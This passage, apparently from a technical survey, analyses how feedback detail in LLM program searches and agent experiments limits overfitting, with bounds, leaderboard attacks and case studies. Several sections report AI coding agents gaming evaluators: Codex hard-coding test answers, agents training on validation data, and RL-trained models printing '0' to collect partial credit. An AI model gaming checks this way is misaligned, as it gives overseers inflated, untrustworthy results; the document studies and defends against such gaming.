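The total number of feedback bits in a search, *k*, is the sum of the bits from each proposal. This total must include everything that reaches the proposer and depends on the test cases. A list showing which of 1,000 cases passed reveals up to 1,000 bits. Gallego's prompts included three speeds for each kernel, or up to 192 bits per proposal, although selection used only one of those speeds.

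Scores can reveal information about the test cases even when the prompt omits them. FunSearch's prompts don't include scores, but the scores influence which two programs appear in them. An island with 40 programs has 1,560 ordered pairs, so the choice of pair can reveal up to 10.6 bits, about twice as much as a rank.

### From bits to a limit on overfitting

Gallego derives a guarantee from this count using a standard argument from *adaptive data analysis*, the study of what goes wrong when people reuse the same data to choose their next question. Suppose the evaluator scores programs on *N* cases drawn at random from a larger population. A program's measured score is its average over those cases, and its true score is its average over the population. *B* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores on one case.

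The first step is to list every program that the search could write. The proof treats the language model's random choices as fixed in advance, and the proposer writes its first program without feedback, so there is only one possible first program. With pass/fail feedback, there are two possible second programs, one for each answer, and four possible third programs. This *feedback tree* contains at most 2ᵏ programs, or at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ with the starting program included. The search will write only a few of them, but the whole list is fixed before anyone draws the test cases.

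For any one program on the list, the chance that its measured score exceeds its true score by more than *r* is at most exp(−2*Nr*²/*B*²), by *Hoeffding's inequality*. With 1,000 cases and *r* equal to a tenth of the range, this bound is about 2 in a billion.

The *union bound* then covers the whole list. The chance that at least one program is that lucky is at most the sum of the individual chances, or 2ᵏ⁺¹ × exp(−2*Nr*²/*B*²). Setting this equal to a small probability β and solving for *r* gives:

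*r* = *B* × √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*) )

With probability at least 1 − β, no program in the search has a measured score more than *r* above its true score. This holds for any proposer, including an adversarial one. Gallego also checked the proof in Lean, taking Hoeffding's inequality as given.

The table applies the formula to 200 proposals scored on 1,000 cases, with β = 0.05.

| Feedback on each proposal | Possible values | Bits per proposal | Bits in 200 proposals | Largest overstatement, as a share of the range |
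|---|---|---|---|---|
| None until the end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Pass/fail | 2 | 1 | 200 | 0.27 |
| 20 bins | 20 | 4.3 | 864 | 0.55 |
| Rank among 40 stored programs | 41 | 5.4 | 1,072 | 0.61 |
| Exact share of 1,000 cases passed | 1,001 | 10.0 | 1,993 | 0.83 |
| 64-bit number | 2⁶⁴ | 64 | 12,800 | 2.11 (no guarantee) |

The first row describes a search that writes 200 programs without feedback and then picks the one with the highest score. Its list has only 200 programs, so the union bound is much smaller. The winner's score may still be inflated, because the highest score is likely to be partly due to luck.

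Even the pass/fail figure allows a large overstatement. On a scale from 0 to 100, a program that scores 80 might have a true score of only 53. A set of 1,000 test cases can support only 23 pass/fail answers if the overstatement is to stay within 10 points.

Gallego's kernel searches had far fewer cases. In a search of ten proposals on three configurations, a score could be overstated by up to 1.33 times the whole range with one bit of feedback per proposal, and by up to 14.9 times with the feedback the prompts contained. Both limits exceed the range itself, so neither guarantees anything. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations with one-bit feedback and about 67,000 with the full feedback. The guarantee also assumes a random sample of configurations, and these three were a fixed set, so strictly it doesn't apply to them.

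*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tightens the count for searches that learn only whether each proposal beat the best so far. Most answers are "no", so a short list of the rounds with an improvement describes the whole history. The first proposal always counts as an improvement, so with ten improvements in 200 rounds, the other nine can fall in about 10¹⁵ ways. Recording the history therefore takes 50 bits instead of 200. The paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.14 of the range, roughly half the table's figure. The search must fix the maximum number of improvements in advance and stop when it reaches that number.

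### One bit at a time is enough to overfit

A simple attack on machine-learning contests can greatly inflate a score using only one-bit answers, so the weak guarantee for pass/fail feedback isn't due to a loose proof.

In such a contest, competitors predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits random guesses at a set of yes/no labels, keeps the submissions that get at least half the labels right, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these small advantages.

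Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated a version of this attack on 1,000 labels, reversing the below-average guesses instead of discarding them. Within 1,000 submissions, the attacker's score rose from 50% to 80%, although the final guess would still get only 50% on new labels. The attack used one bit from each submission (whether it scored above half). With 1,000 bits and 1,000 cases, the formula allows a score to be overstated by at most 59 points, so this crude attack's 30 points were about half the maximum.

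Gallego proves a similar result for programs, which, unlike a fixed list of guesses, can recognise a test case and behave differently on it. Suppose packing lists come in 12 equally common types that a program can tell apart, and the evaluator has drawn 48 lists. On average there are four of each type, but chance makes some types more common in the sample than others.

The proposer takes the types in pairs. For the first pair, it submits a program that does better than usual on type 1 and worse by the same amount on type 2. If the evaluator reports an improvement, the test set contains more lists of type 1 than of type 2. After six such comparisons, the proposer combines the results into one program that favours the more common type in every pair. This program's true score is unchanged, because all the types are equally common in the population, but its measured score is higher.

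In general, with *m* types and a payoff that can shift by σ in either direction, *m*/2 comparisons raise the measured score by at least (σ/8) × √(*m*/*N*) on average. In the example with 48 lists, the theorem guarantees a gain of about 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and Gallego's simulation gave 14. The upper limit for six bits and 48 cases is about 29 points. The lower and upper limits both grow with the square root of *k*/*N*, so no proof could improve much on the formula in the table.

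The theorem compares every program with the same reference program, whereas a keep-the-better search compares each new program with the current best. This difference doesn't protect the search, because the proposer can apply each trade-off to the current best program and still learn from the answer which of the two types is more common.

The attack depends on programs being able to identify the test cases, and real evaluators often make this easy. Gallego's kernels received the size, modulus or degree as an ordinary input, which was enough to identify the test being run.

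### When the cases are too numerous to guess

A program can't be tailored to particular test cases if there is no realistic chance of guessing them. Gallego quantifies this for programs that treat up to *L* named values specially. If no single value has a probability above μ, the average overstatement is at most 2σ*L* × √(μ/*N*).

Take a number-theoretic transform, a routine used in lattice cryptography. A designer who holds out a different modulus is choosing from a short public menu, because the standards use only a few, such as 3329, 8380417 and 12289. A program can contain a branch for each. A designer who instead holds out an input size from a window of about 100,000 values leaves the program little to guess. With 128 named values and 2,048 cases, the overstatement is at most 0.018σ for the sizes, while the earlier attack is guaranteed at least 0.031σ when the cases fall into 128 recognisable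 types. (In simulation it reached about 0.14σ.)

The proof uses a fixed set of named values, which limits what it shows about the cases used during the search. There are countless possible packing lists, but program D needs to recognise only the twenty that the evaluator uses, and a proposer that sees those lists can copy them into the code. A huge number of possible cases therefore protects a held-out test set better than one the proposer can read.

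Programs can also treat a range of cases differently without naming each one. For example, a branch for "sizes below 5,000" covers thousands of values. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, Gallego found that an attack using such groups inflated the score about 45 times as much as one using individual values. The bucket-sorting kernels that relied on evenly spread points similarly exploited a general property of the data. Detecting this kind of overfitting requires testing on different data.

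### Recovering hidden answers from precise scores

Precise scores let an attacker do much more than exploit chance imbalances. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) recovered every hidden answer in the first stage of a contest on the platform Kaggle to sort 512 cervical scans into three types. Competitors submitted a probability for each type, and the leaderboard returned the *log loss*, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the correct type.

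Whitehill's small example has two scans. The submission gives the first scan probabilities of *e*⁻² for type 1 and *e*⁻¹ for type 2, with the remainder on type 3. It gives the second scan *e*⁻⁸ and *e*⁻⁴, again with the remainder on type 3. These odd numbers make every combination of true answers produce a different score:

| | Second scan is type 1 | Second scan is type 2 | Second scan is type 3 |
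|---|---|---|---|
| **First scan is type 1** | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| **First scan is type 2** | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| **First scan is type 3** | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

A score of 3.00 therefore reveals both answers. If the leaderboard rounded to whole numbers, the nine combinations would share at most six scores, so some would be impossible to tell apart.

In the contest, Whitehill eventually worked out the answers for six scans at a time. Six scans have 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of answers, so each score had to reveal about 9.5 bits. After 98 rounds the attack had recovered all 512 answers, which gave a loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848, without training a classifier. When the organisers later ranked everyone on a larger test set, the entry dropped to 225th.

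Whitehill also varied the precision of the score, so the experiment is one of the few direct measurements of how score detail affects an exploit. The simulated leaderboard computed scores on a fixed, secret subset of 512 of 2,048 cases, and the attacker tried to infer the labels of that subset in batches of four. Random guessing would get a third of the labels right.

| Decimal places in the score | Labels inferred correctly |
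|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

Each figure is an average over 100 simulations. Rounding weakened the attack, but the attacker tested labels in batches of four at every precision. Someone who knew that the scores had only one decimal place could test fewer labels at a time and use more submissions, so the table probably overstates the protection rounding gives. The table also measures a deliberate attack, whereas a language model in a program search usually writes programs meant to be faster or better.

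When the score is the number of correct answers, mathematicians know roughly how many queries an attacker needs to work out all the answers. The problem is the same as finding counterfeit coins with a spring scale, where each weighing shows only how many of the chosen coins are fake. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (Martinsson, 2022) reports that finding *n* yes/no answers takes at least *n*/log₂(*n* + 1) queries, and that about 2*n*/log₂ *n* are enough for large *n*. For 1,000 answers, these formulas give 101 and roughly 200, although the second leaves out a correction that still matters at this size. With pass/fail feedback, an attacker would need at least 1,000 queries.

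The guarantees in the table therefore aren't very pessimistic for exact scores. After 200 exact counts on 1,000 yes/no cases, they allow a score to be overstated by 0.83 of the range. By then, an ideal attacker could know nearly all the answers and store them in the program.

An exact score can reveal even more if each case contributes a different amount. In the BinaryValue puzzle, each bit of a hidden *n*-bit string is worth a different power of two. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* shows that about log₂ *n* + 2 exact scores (12 for 1,000 bits) are enough to find the string, even when the order of the weights is also secret. Whitehill's odd probabilities worked in the same way, by giving each answer its own recognisable effect on the total.

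Ranks alone can also reveal the answers, but more slowly. Zheng describes an attacker who enters a contest under two names and sees no scores. The attacker copies the leading entry, changes one label and submits it under the other name. If the second name overtakes the first, the change was correct. Repeating this for each label eventually gives a perfect entry. A search that keeps exact ranks lets its proposer do the same by comparing a program with a copy that differs on a single case.

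*Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) had earlier shown that AUC, another common contest score, can reveal a few labels with certainty. It proposes adding noise to the scores, limiting the number of submissions and not reusing test cases. All three safeguards reduce what an attacker can learn without making the score coarser.

### The Ladder: reporting only clear improvements

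Blum and Hardt designed their leaderboard, the Ladder, to resist such attacks. It uses a step size, η, and keeps a record of the best published score. If a new entry beats the record by more than η, the Ladder publishes the entry's score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old record. With a step of 0.05 and a record of 0.60, the Ladder returns 0.60 for an entry that scores 0.64 and 0.65 for one that scores 0.66.

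The benefit comes mainly from how rarely the answer changes. With a step of 0.05, the record can rise only about 20 times, however long the search lasts. A list of the rounds in which the record rose, with its new values, describes the whole history. Blum and Hardt show that this list takes at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4*T*/η) bits for *T* rounds and a step of η.

| Feedback | Bits in 200 rounds | Bits in 10,000 rounds |
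|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail every round | 200 | 10,000 |
| 20 bins every round | 864 | 43,219 |
| Ladder with a step of 0.05 | 307 | 431 |

Pass/fail feedback reveals less than the Ladder in a short search, but it can reveal over twenty times as much in a long one, even though each answer is only one bit. With 1,000 cases and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives no guarantee for pass/fail, but for the Ladder it still limits the overstatement to 0.39 of the range, plus the rounding.

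Blum and Hardt prove that the majority-vote attack still works if the leaderboard rounds every score to the nearest 1/√*n*, which is about 1.6 percentage points for the 4,000 labels in their experiment. Under the Ladder, most random guesses fail to beat the record, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. In the experiment, the attack on the Ladder gained little more than would be expected by luck from many random guesses.

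Zheng points out that the separate test against η is unnecessary because the rounding already supplies a margin, since an entry must beat the record by half a step before the rounded score changes. The guarantee still requires many test cases. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a leaderboard needs about 1,000 cases to be accurate to 0.1 and about a million to be accurate to 0.01.

Zheng also found a weakness in a second version of the Ladder, which sets its own margin with a statistical test and publishes scores to the nearest case. If an entry differs from the record entry on only two labels, the test estimates very little noise and sets a margin of about 1.4 cases. Correcting both labels exceeds that margin, so an attacker can keep raising the score two cases at a time. Small edits are normal in program search, so a fixed margin looks safer than one that shrinks with the size of the change.

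The guarantee also assumes one record per competitor. Someone who opens a new account for each entry sees every score, so the Ladder no longer helps. Islands could cause the same problem in program search. If ten islands each kept their own record with a step of 0.05, the records could rise about 200 times in total, enough for one to rise on every proposal in a 200-round search. A single record for the whole search would avoid this.

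It's less clear how much the Ladder would slow genuine progress in a program search. Blum and Hardt applied the version with the automatic margin to 1,785 entries from a finished Kaggle contest, and the top ten barely changed. But those competitors could measure small improvements on training data. A proposer in a program search usually has only the evaluator, so its reported score could stay flat for many rounds while real gains remain smaller than the step.

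Another way to limit what a search learns about the test cases is to score each program on a new random subset of them (Blanc, 2023, *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*). If each subset has *w* of the *n* cases and the score has *r* possible values, each score reveals on average at most 4*w*(*r* − 1)/*n* units of information about the whole set. For a pass/fail test on 20 of 1,000 cases, that limit is 0.08 per program. Reporting how many of the 20 passed, which has 21 possible values, raises it to 1.6. Combining coarse scores with small subsets therefore keeps the limit low, but a program's score then depends partly on which cases it happened to get.

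### Why evaluator defects escape the bound

All these guarantees limit the gap between a program's score on the test cases and the score the same evaluator would give it on new cases. A program that exploits a defect in the evaluator does just as well on new cases, so there is no gap to limit.

Program E is useless because it leaves out the biggest items, but the guarantee still holds because its measured score is close to its true score as the formula defines it. The same is true of the scheduler that placed 3 of 300 transactions and the cache rule that kept every token. More test cases would only make the estimates of their worthless scores more precise.

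The guarantee also covers only the population from which the cases are drawn. For the tiling programs that Georgiev and colleagues scored only on perfect squares, the formula's true score is an average over perfect squares, so the bound doesn't cover other sizes.

Evaluator defects also take very little information to find. The proposer has to learn up to 1,000 bits to fit a program to 1,000 yes/no answers. To exploit a missing check, it only has to write one program that skips some work and learn from a single bit that the evaluator accepted it. It doesn't need even that bit if its first attempt is an exploit. Reducing the feedback from 64 bits to one therefore makes fitting the answers much slower but barely affects exploiting a missing check.

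This gives a better reason than the introduction's toy example to expect coarse scores to work mainly against test-case overfitting. Coarse scores can still delay a defect exploit that takes many small steps, as in the race model, but the information bound doesn't guarantee this.

### A worst case, not a forecast

The bound describes what the most effective possible proposer could do with the feedback. An ordinary search may use most of the bits it receives to find real improvements, or not use them at all. So the table doesn't imply that a search with 20 bins will overfit twice as much as one with pass/fail feedback.

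FunSearch used 20 packing lists and around a million samples. Even at one bit per sample, the limit would be more than 100 times the whole range of scores, yet its rules still beat best fit on new lists. The formula also guaranteed nothing for Gallego's kernels, but most of the speedups carried over.

In *VHarness-SRSI*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how overfitting changed as the proposer saw more information. Their proposer, Claude Opus 5, evolved the code around a fixed vision-language model that answers questions about long videos. In the most restricted version, it saw only which questions the model answered correctly and some counts, such as the number of video frames used. A second version added the questions, answer options and records of each run, and a third added frames from the videos. They ran each version three times at each of three test-set sizes.

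Even the restricted version revealed one bit per question on every proposal. At that rate, the formula gives no guarantee from the third proposal onward, however many questions there are. But the evolved programs scored only 2.0 percentage points higher on the questions used in the search than on new ones. With the most detailed feedback, the gap was 3.2 points. Programs people had written without seeing the questions showed no gap.

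The extra detail weakened the link between a higher search score and better performance on new questions more than the average gap suggests. When one evolved program beat another by a point in the search, on average 0.54 points of that lead carried over to new questions in the restricted version, compared with 0.30 in the most detailed one. Noise accounted for about 15% of the differences in every version, so nearly all the loss came from programs fitting the particular questions used in the search.

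The restricted searches also produced final programs that did at least as well on new questions as those from the other two versions, so in this experiment, removing feedback reduced overfitting without slowing genuine progress. But the experiment is better evidence for hiding test cases than for rounding scores, because Lin and colleagues removed the content of the cases, and all three versions still showed the result on every question.

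Researchers have reused some machine-learning benchmarks for years, yet later studies with new test sets found that most of the gains were real. Bertran and colleagues argue that real searches overfit less than they could partly because successful methods usually have short descriptions, such as a familiar design with a few changed settings. A short description has little room for facts about individual test cases. In their experiments, a fresh agent given only the training data and a 32-token summary could largely match the model that an earlier agent had found through a long search.

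The same argument suggests limiting program length. The set of possible short programs is fixed before the test cases are drawn, so we can take the union bound over programs instead of over possible feedback. FunSearch's short functions have less room for stored answers than AlphaEvolve's whole files. The resulting guarantee is still loose, because even a 32-token program with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can encode about 530 bits.

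A designer who only wants to know whether the final program has overfitted can find out with much less effort by testing it on 1,000 new cases drawn from the same population. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how much the score overstates the program's true performance to about 0.04 of the score range, however detailed the feedback was during the search. Coarse feedback is more useful when new cases are scarce, or when the aim is to keep the search from using up its proposals on overfitted programs.

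## Do agents overfit less when told only whether they improved?

In the closest controlled experiment so far, research agents did about as well when told only whether each new model was an improvement as when they saw its exact score. But the experiment can't show whether one-bit feedback reduces overfitting, because the agents that saw exact scores hardly overfitted either.

### One bit in place of a score

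Bertran and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus a machine-learning task, some starting code and a set of training data. Each agent edited the code, trained a model, submitted it and used the feedback to decide what to try next. The feedback came from separate validation data that the agent couldn't open.

Five of the eight tasks involve classification: census records by income, short texts by sentiment, synthetic gene-expression data, and two collections of images (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). The other three are to train a language model, an image generator, and a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer.

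In one version of the experiment, the agent receives the validation score. In the other, the evaluator works like this:

```
best = none
for each submitted model, up to 50:
    score it on the validation data
    if it beats best:
        best = this model
        answer "improved"
        stop if this was the 7th improvement
    otherwise:
        answer "not improved"
```

Telling agents only whether they improved resembles Blum and Hardt's Ladder, but it gives one bit of feedback and never a score. It also has no minimum step, so getting one more case right counts as an improvement.

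Both versions keep a model only if it beats the best one so far, so the experiment changes what the proposer sees without changing the selection rule. Few comparisons in earlier sections did this.

### Fourteen million possible histories

For seven improvements in 50 rounds, the previous section's counting method gives 13,983,816 possible histories, or about 24 bits. The union bound therefore has to cover only about 14 million models.

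For the *j*-th improvement, the margin of error is:

ε*ⱼ* = √( ln(2*Nⱼ*/δ*ⱼ*) / (2*n*) )

*Nⱼ* is the number of possible histories up to that improvement, *n* is the number of validation cases, and δ*ⱼ* is the chance of error allowed for that improvement. Bertran and colleagues divided a total error chance of 5% equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 cases, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

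Exact scores give a much weaker guarantee. Fifty scores on 5,000 right-or-wrong cases can reveal about 614 bits, and by the previous section's formula, the score could then be too high by about 21 points.

The one-bit margins can be even tighter, because the formula assumes the worst case, an accuracy near 50%. If a model is right 94% of the time, its score varies less by chance, and a version of the formula for right-or-wrong answers roughly halves the margin. The table gives the tighter margins for the final models.

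| Task | Validation cases | Final accuracy | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 |
| Census incomes | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 |
| Sentiment | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 |

The five measured gaps between validation and held-out accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within their margins. The margins are narrow enough to confirm some of the progress during a run, since two models whose intervals don't overlap must differ in true accuracy.

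### Equal results, but little overfitting to reduce

The one-bit agents, which were told only whether they had improved, matched or slightly exceeded the exact-score agents on held-out data in all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues ran each version three times per task and compared the learning curves without a significance test, so the slight advantages could easily be luck.

They suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, with effects large enough to show up in yes-or-no feedback. The agents could also have measured small differences themselves by setting aside some of their training examples, since they had at least 20,000 on most tasks. A proposer that writes packing rules or GPU kernels often has only the evaluator's feedback, so one-bit feedback might slow it more.

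The result also provides little evidence about coarse selection, because the evaluator compared exact scores before reporting whether the agent had improved. A fixed pass mark or wide score bins would have hidden small improvements.

When the agents saw exact scores, the validation and held-out curves stayed close together on all eight tasks, so one-bit feedback had almost no overfitting to reduce. The experiment also can't show an effect on evaluator-defect exploits, because Bertran and colleagues looked only for gaps between validation and held-out results, and a defect exploit produces no such gap.

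Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, reached a similar conclusion about agents that compete in past Kaggle contests. Earlier systems had seemed to overfit during long searches. Their agents could report their own scores, bugs sometimes inflated the results, and the data split could change between attempts. *AIRA2* kept the split constant, hid the labels, calculated scores outside the agents' control and used a third set of data to choose the final program. Its agents kept improving, from an average percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. The researchers attribute most of the earlier "overfitting" to noisy evaluation, which they reduced while still showing agents a numerical score.

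### Searches that did overfit

Overfitting was easier to find when the test set was small and the agent could read it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran appear in a speech-recognition transcript. The evaluator returned an exact error score and printed the correct verse numbers in its failure reports.

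OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into its final program in each of three runs. One of these programs contained a lookup from a single garbled transcript to its answer. Claude Code had the same instructions and feedback but wrote no verse numbers into its programs.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then removed the answers from the failure reports, held back some recordings as a test set, told the agents about the test set, and isolated the runs from one another. The hard-coded answers disappeared. They made all four changes together, so we can't tell which one mattered, but none of them made the score less detailed.

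Some overfitting remained. In two of the three new Codex runs, the error was below 0.01 on the 151 recordings used in the search but 0.08 to 0.09 on new ones. The extra tuning seems to have wasted effort without doing harm. Excluding the rare recordings without Quranic verses, Codex's programs still had a lower average error on new recordings than Claude's (0.085 against 0.121).

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used more runs and also found measurable overfitting, which it nearly eliminated with limited feedback and a stricter rule for accepting changes. A small language model proposed improvements to a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds. The paper's method, REUSE, adopts a change only if a statistical test, adjusted for every possible history of decisions, shows an improvement. It tells the model only which change, if any, was adopted.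 The table compares REUSE with two other rules over 30 runs each, using 2,000 evaluation cases.

| Rule for adopting a change | Changes adopted per run | Adopted changes that didn't help, all runs | Real improvement (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary significance test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

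REUSE achieved the same real improvement as the simplest rule while adopting a quarter as many changes. But it also used a different acceptance test from the other rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the scores. An ordinary significance test alone removed most of the useless changes. The proposer also had feedback from 20,000 separate development examples, so it wasn't relying only on the adoption decisions.

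Every overstatement in the table is under half a point, but this is reassuring only about agents that aren't trying to exploit the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026) deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* Their attacker submits thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combines the rules by majority vote.

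When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker still took a false first place in 48.5% of trials. The leaderboard's error, averaged over the benchmarks, reached 4.1 points in the worst tenth of trials. Those figures rose to 95.2% and 8.4 points when the leaderboard instead revealed the sub-scores of every submission that no earlier submission had beaten on all of them. With several sub-scores, more submissions count as improvements, so even a leaderboard that reports only improvements reveals much more.

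### Agents that could open the validation data

Bertran and colleagues also deliberately made their agents overfit. They told the agents that their only goal was to maximise the validation result, and let them open the validation data. On some tasks they also shrank that data, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, or added wrong labels.

The agents soon began training on the validation data. Bertran and colleagues examined 102 checkpoints, the points where a run set a new record. At 38 of them, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one.

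This test changed the instructions and the access to data, so it provides no evidence about the effect of score detail. An agent that can open the validation data can calculate its exact score, whatever the evaluator reports.

### Detecting overfitting with a short prompt

The deliberate overfitting served to test a detection method, which relies on short descriptions having little room for facts about individual cases. The method has three steps:

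1. One agent reads the logs of the search and summarises the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens.
2. A fresh agent receives only the summary and the training data, and trains a new model.
3. If the original model's validation result is more than 5% better than the new model's, the method flags the original as overfitted.

It flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints, a sensitivity of 100%. It also flagged 6 of the other 64, which gives a specificity of 91%.

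In the ordinary searches with exact scores, a fresh agent given a 32-token summary of an honest strategy came within 5% of the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With a blank summary, it did only about as well as the first model in a search. A typical summary, for the sentiment task, named a standard language model and a few training settings.

The detection rates may not hold for ordinary searches. Every overfitted checkpoint had a gap above 10%, so the test doesn't show how well the method detects smaller gaps. False alarms would also make up a larger share of flags if overfitting were rarer. If 5% of winning programs were overfitted and the rates stayed the same, almost two in three flags would be wrong.

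The method should also miss many of the exploits in earlier sections. Compression can detect a program that stores many facts about the test cases, but these exploits each rely on a single fact that is easy to describe. "Leave out the biggest items", "return every token" and "add a fast path for degree 2" all fit easily into 128 tokens. A fresh agent that followed one of these summaries would write the same exploit, and the same evaluator would give it the same high score.

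### Adding comments to the score

Two other experiments compared a plain score with more detailed feedback. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) evolved programs that control a shopping agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A judge program developed on clothing purchases stood in for the true rewards, which were not available to the search. It scored the agent's purchases of other goods and wrote comments on them, for example that a rug was the wrong size.

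Teng and colleagues ran the search five times with the comments and five times without. In both versions, the judge's scores determined which programs survived. The table shows the average true reward and its standard deviation across runs.

| Feedback to the proposer | Tasks used in the search | New tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.6579 ± 0.0216 | 0.6608 ± 0.0175 | −0.0029 |
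| Score and comments | 0.6984 ± 0.0730 | 0.6869 ± 0.0613 | +0.0115 |

With comments, rewards were higher on both sets of tasks. About two-thirds of the gain carried over to new tasks, so the reward gap between the two sets widened by 0.0144.

According to *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, a gap like this can come from harder hidden cases, differences in scoring or noise, as well as from overfitting. The benchmark therefore compares an agent's gap with that of a fixed reference design where one exists. In the shopping experiment, the score-only version can serve as the reference because it used the same two sets of tasks. This leaves noise as the main concern.

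Noise alone could explain the whole effect. Teng and colleagues also ran the version with comments in their main experiment, with the same tasks and number of rounds. There the rewards were 0.7797 on the search tasks and 0.7915 on new ones, so the gap had the opposite sign. The two sets of runs differed by more than the comments appeared to add, and Teng and colleagues call the gain from comments uncertain.

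### Detailed memory in a search for trading rules

In *Auditing LLM Program Search for Bermudan Stopping with Primal–Dual Certificates*, Qian (2026) tested detailed feedback on a finance problem. A Bermudan option lets its holder collect a payoff on any one of several fixed dates. The evolved program decides on each date whether to collect or wait, and the evaluator estimates its value by simulation.

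One model planned each change and another wrote the code. In the score-only version, the planner saw each earlier program's identifier and overall score, and whether it had run. In the detailed version, the planner also saw results for individual contracts, their uncertainty, and records of how the programs behaved. Qian ran six matched pairs of attempts, all starting from the same standard regression method.

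Detailed memory showed no benefit. Two of the six detailed attempts timed out, and the other four produced programs that scored worse than the starting one. All six score-only attempts finished, and five of them also produced programs that scored worse.

The remaining score-only program's score improved from 0.2011 to 0.2008 (lower is better), but on new contracts it did worse than the starting program, scoring 0.0758 against 0.0746. Qian traced the apparent gain to the scoring formula, which adds a margin for simulation error. The program's estimated payoff had fallen slightly, but the margin had shrunk by more.

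This was a small exploit, because the score improved while the estimated payoff got worse. It came from the version with less feedback, but one exploit in six attempts, compared with none in four with more feedback, is no evidence that less feedback causes exploits. The opposite also happened by chance, when one program written with detailed memory scored worse than the starting program in the search but slightly better on new contracts.

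The task left little room for either version to succeed. On six contracts whose value is known almost exactly, the starting program was already within simulation error of the best possible result. Each attempt also lasted only one round, so the planner could not learn from its own changes. Qian suggests that future tests include a deliberately weakened starting program, which a working search should be able to repair.

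## Does partial credit create new exploits?

Partial credit can create new exploits because it adds points for things that aren't the goal. Rounding a score less also makes it more detailed, but it gives the search nothing new to exploit because the score still measures the same thing.

Most of the evidence comes from training models to write code. Several research groups doing this dropped or avoided partial credit because models learned to collect it without solving the problem. Training differs from a search with a fixed model, so these results only partly apply to such a search.

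### Rounding makes ties, but partial credit can reverse the order

Rounding can turn one program's lead over another into a tie, but it can't reverse their order. Partial credit adds points for something else, such as running without a crash, and those points can put the worse program ahead.

Suppose the task is to read a list of numbers and print the length of the longest run of equal values. The evaluator has ten tests, and the right answer is never 0. The table compares a pass/fail score with two kinds of partial credit that researchers have used in training. The staged score, from *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), gives 0.2 to code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The no-crash rule gives 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for wrong output without a crash.

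| Program | Tests passed | Pass/fail | Staged score | No-crash rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Right method, wrong on one special case | 9 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Prints "0" whatever the input | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Right method, but never prints the result | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Right method, but crashes while reading the input | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last two programs are each about one line away from being correct, yet the staged score ranks both below the "0" program, which ignores its input. All three tie under pass/fail scoring. The no-crash rule also gives the "0" program the same score as one that gets nine tests right. The "0" program is an evaluator-defect exploit under either kind of partial credit, because it earns the same points whatever the tests are.

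The share of tests passed is harder to classify. If the goal is a fully correct program, the share is partial credit, since a program that fails any test is still wrong. If the goal is to handle as many inputs as possible, the share is the objective, and a pass/fail score is a rounded version of it.

### Models that learned to print "0"

The no-crash rule comes from *Agnostics*, in which Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, to solve competition problems in the programming language Lua. Their normal reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In two extra runs, they also gave 0.2 for wrong output without a crash. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt, counting only full passes.

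| Reward in training | LiveCodeBench problems | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full passes only | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With partial credit, run 1 | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With partial credit, run 2 | 20.16 | 15.62 |

During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full passes. The programs the researchers inspected often ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", which the model's output called a "draft" answer. The researchers also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, and models hard-coded the answers to those tests.

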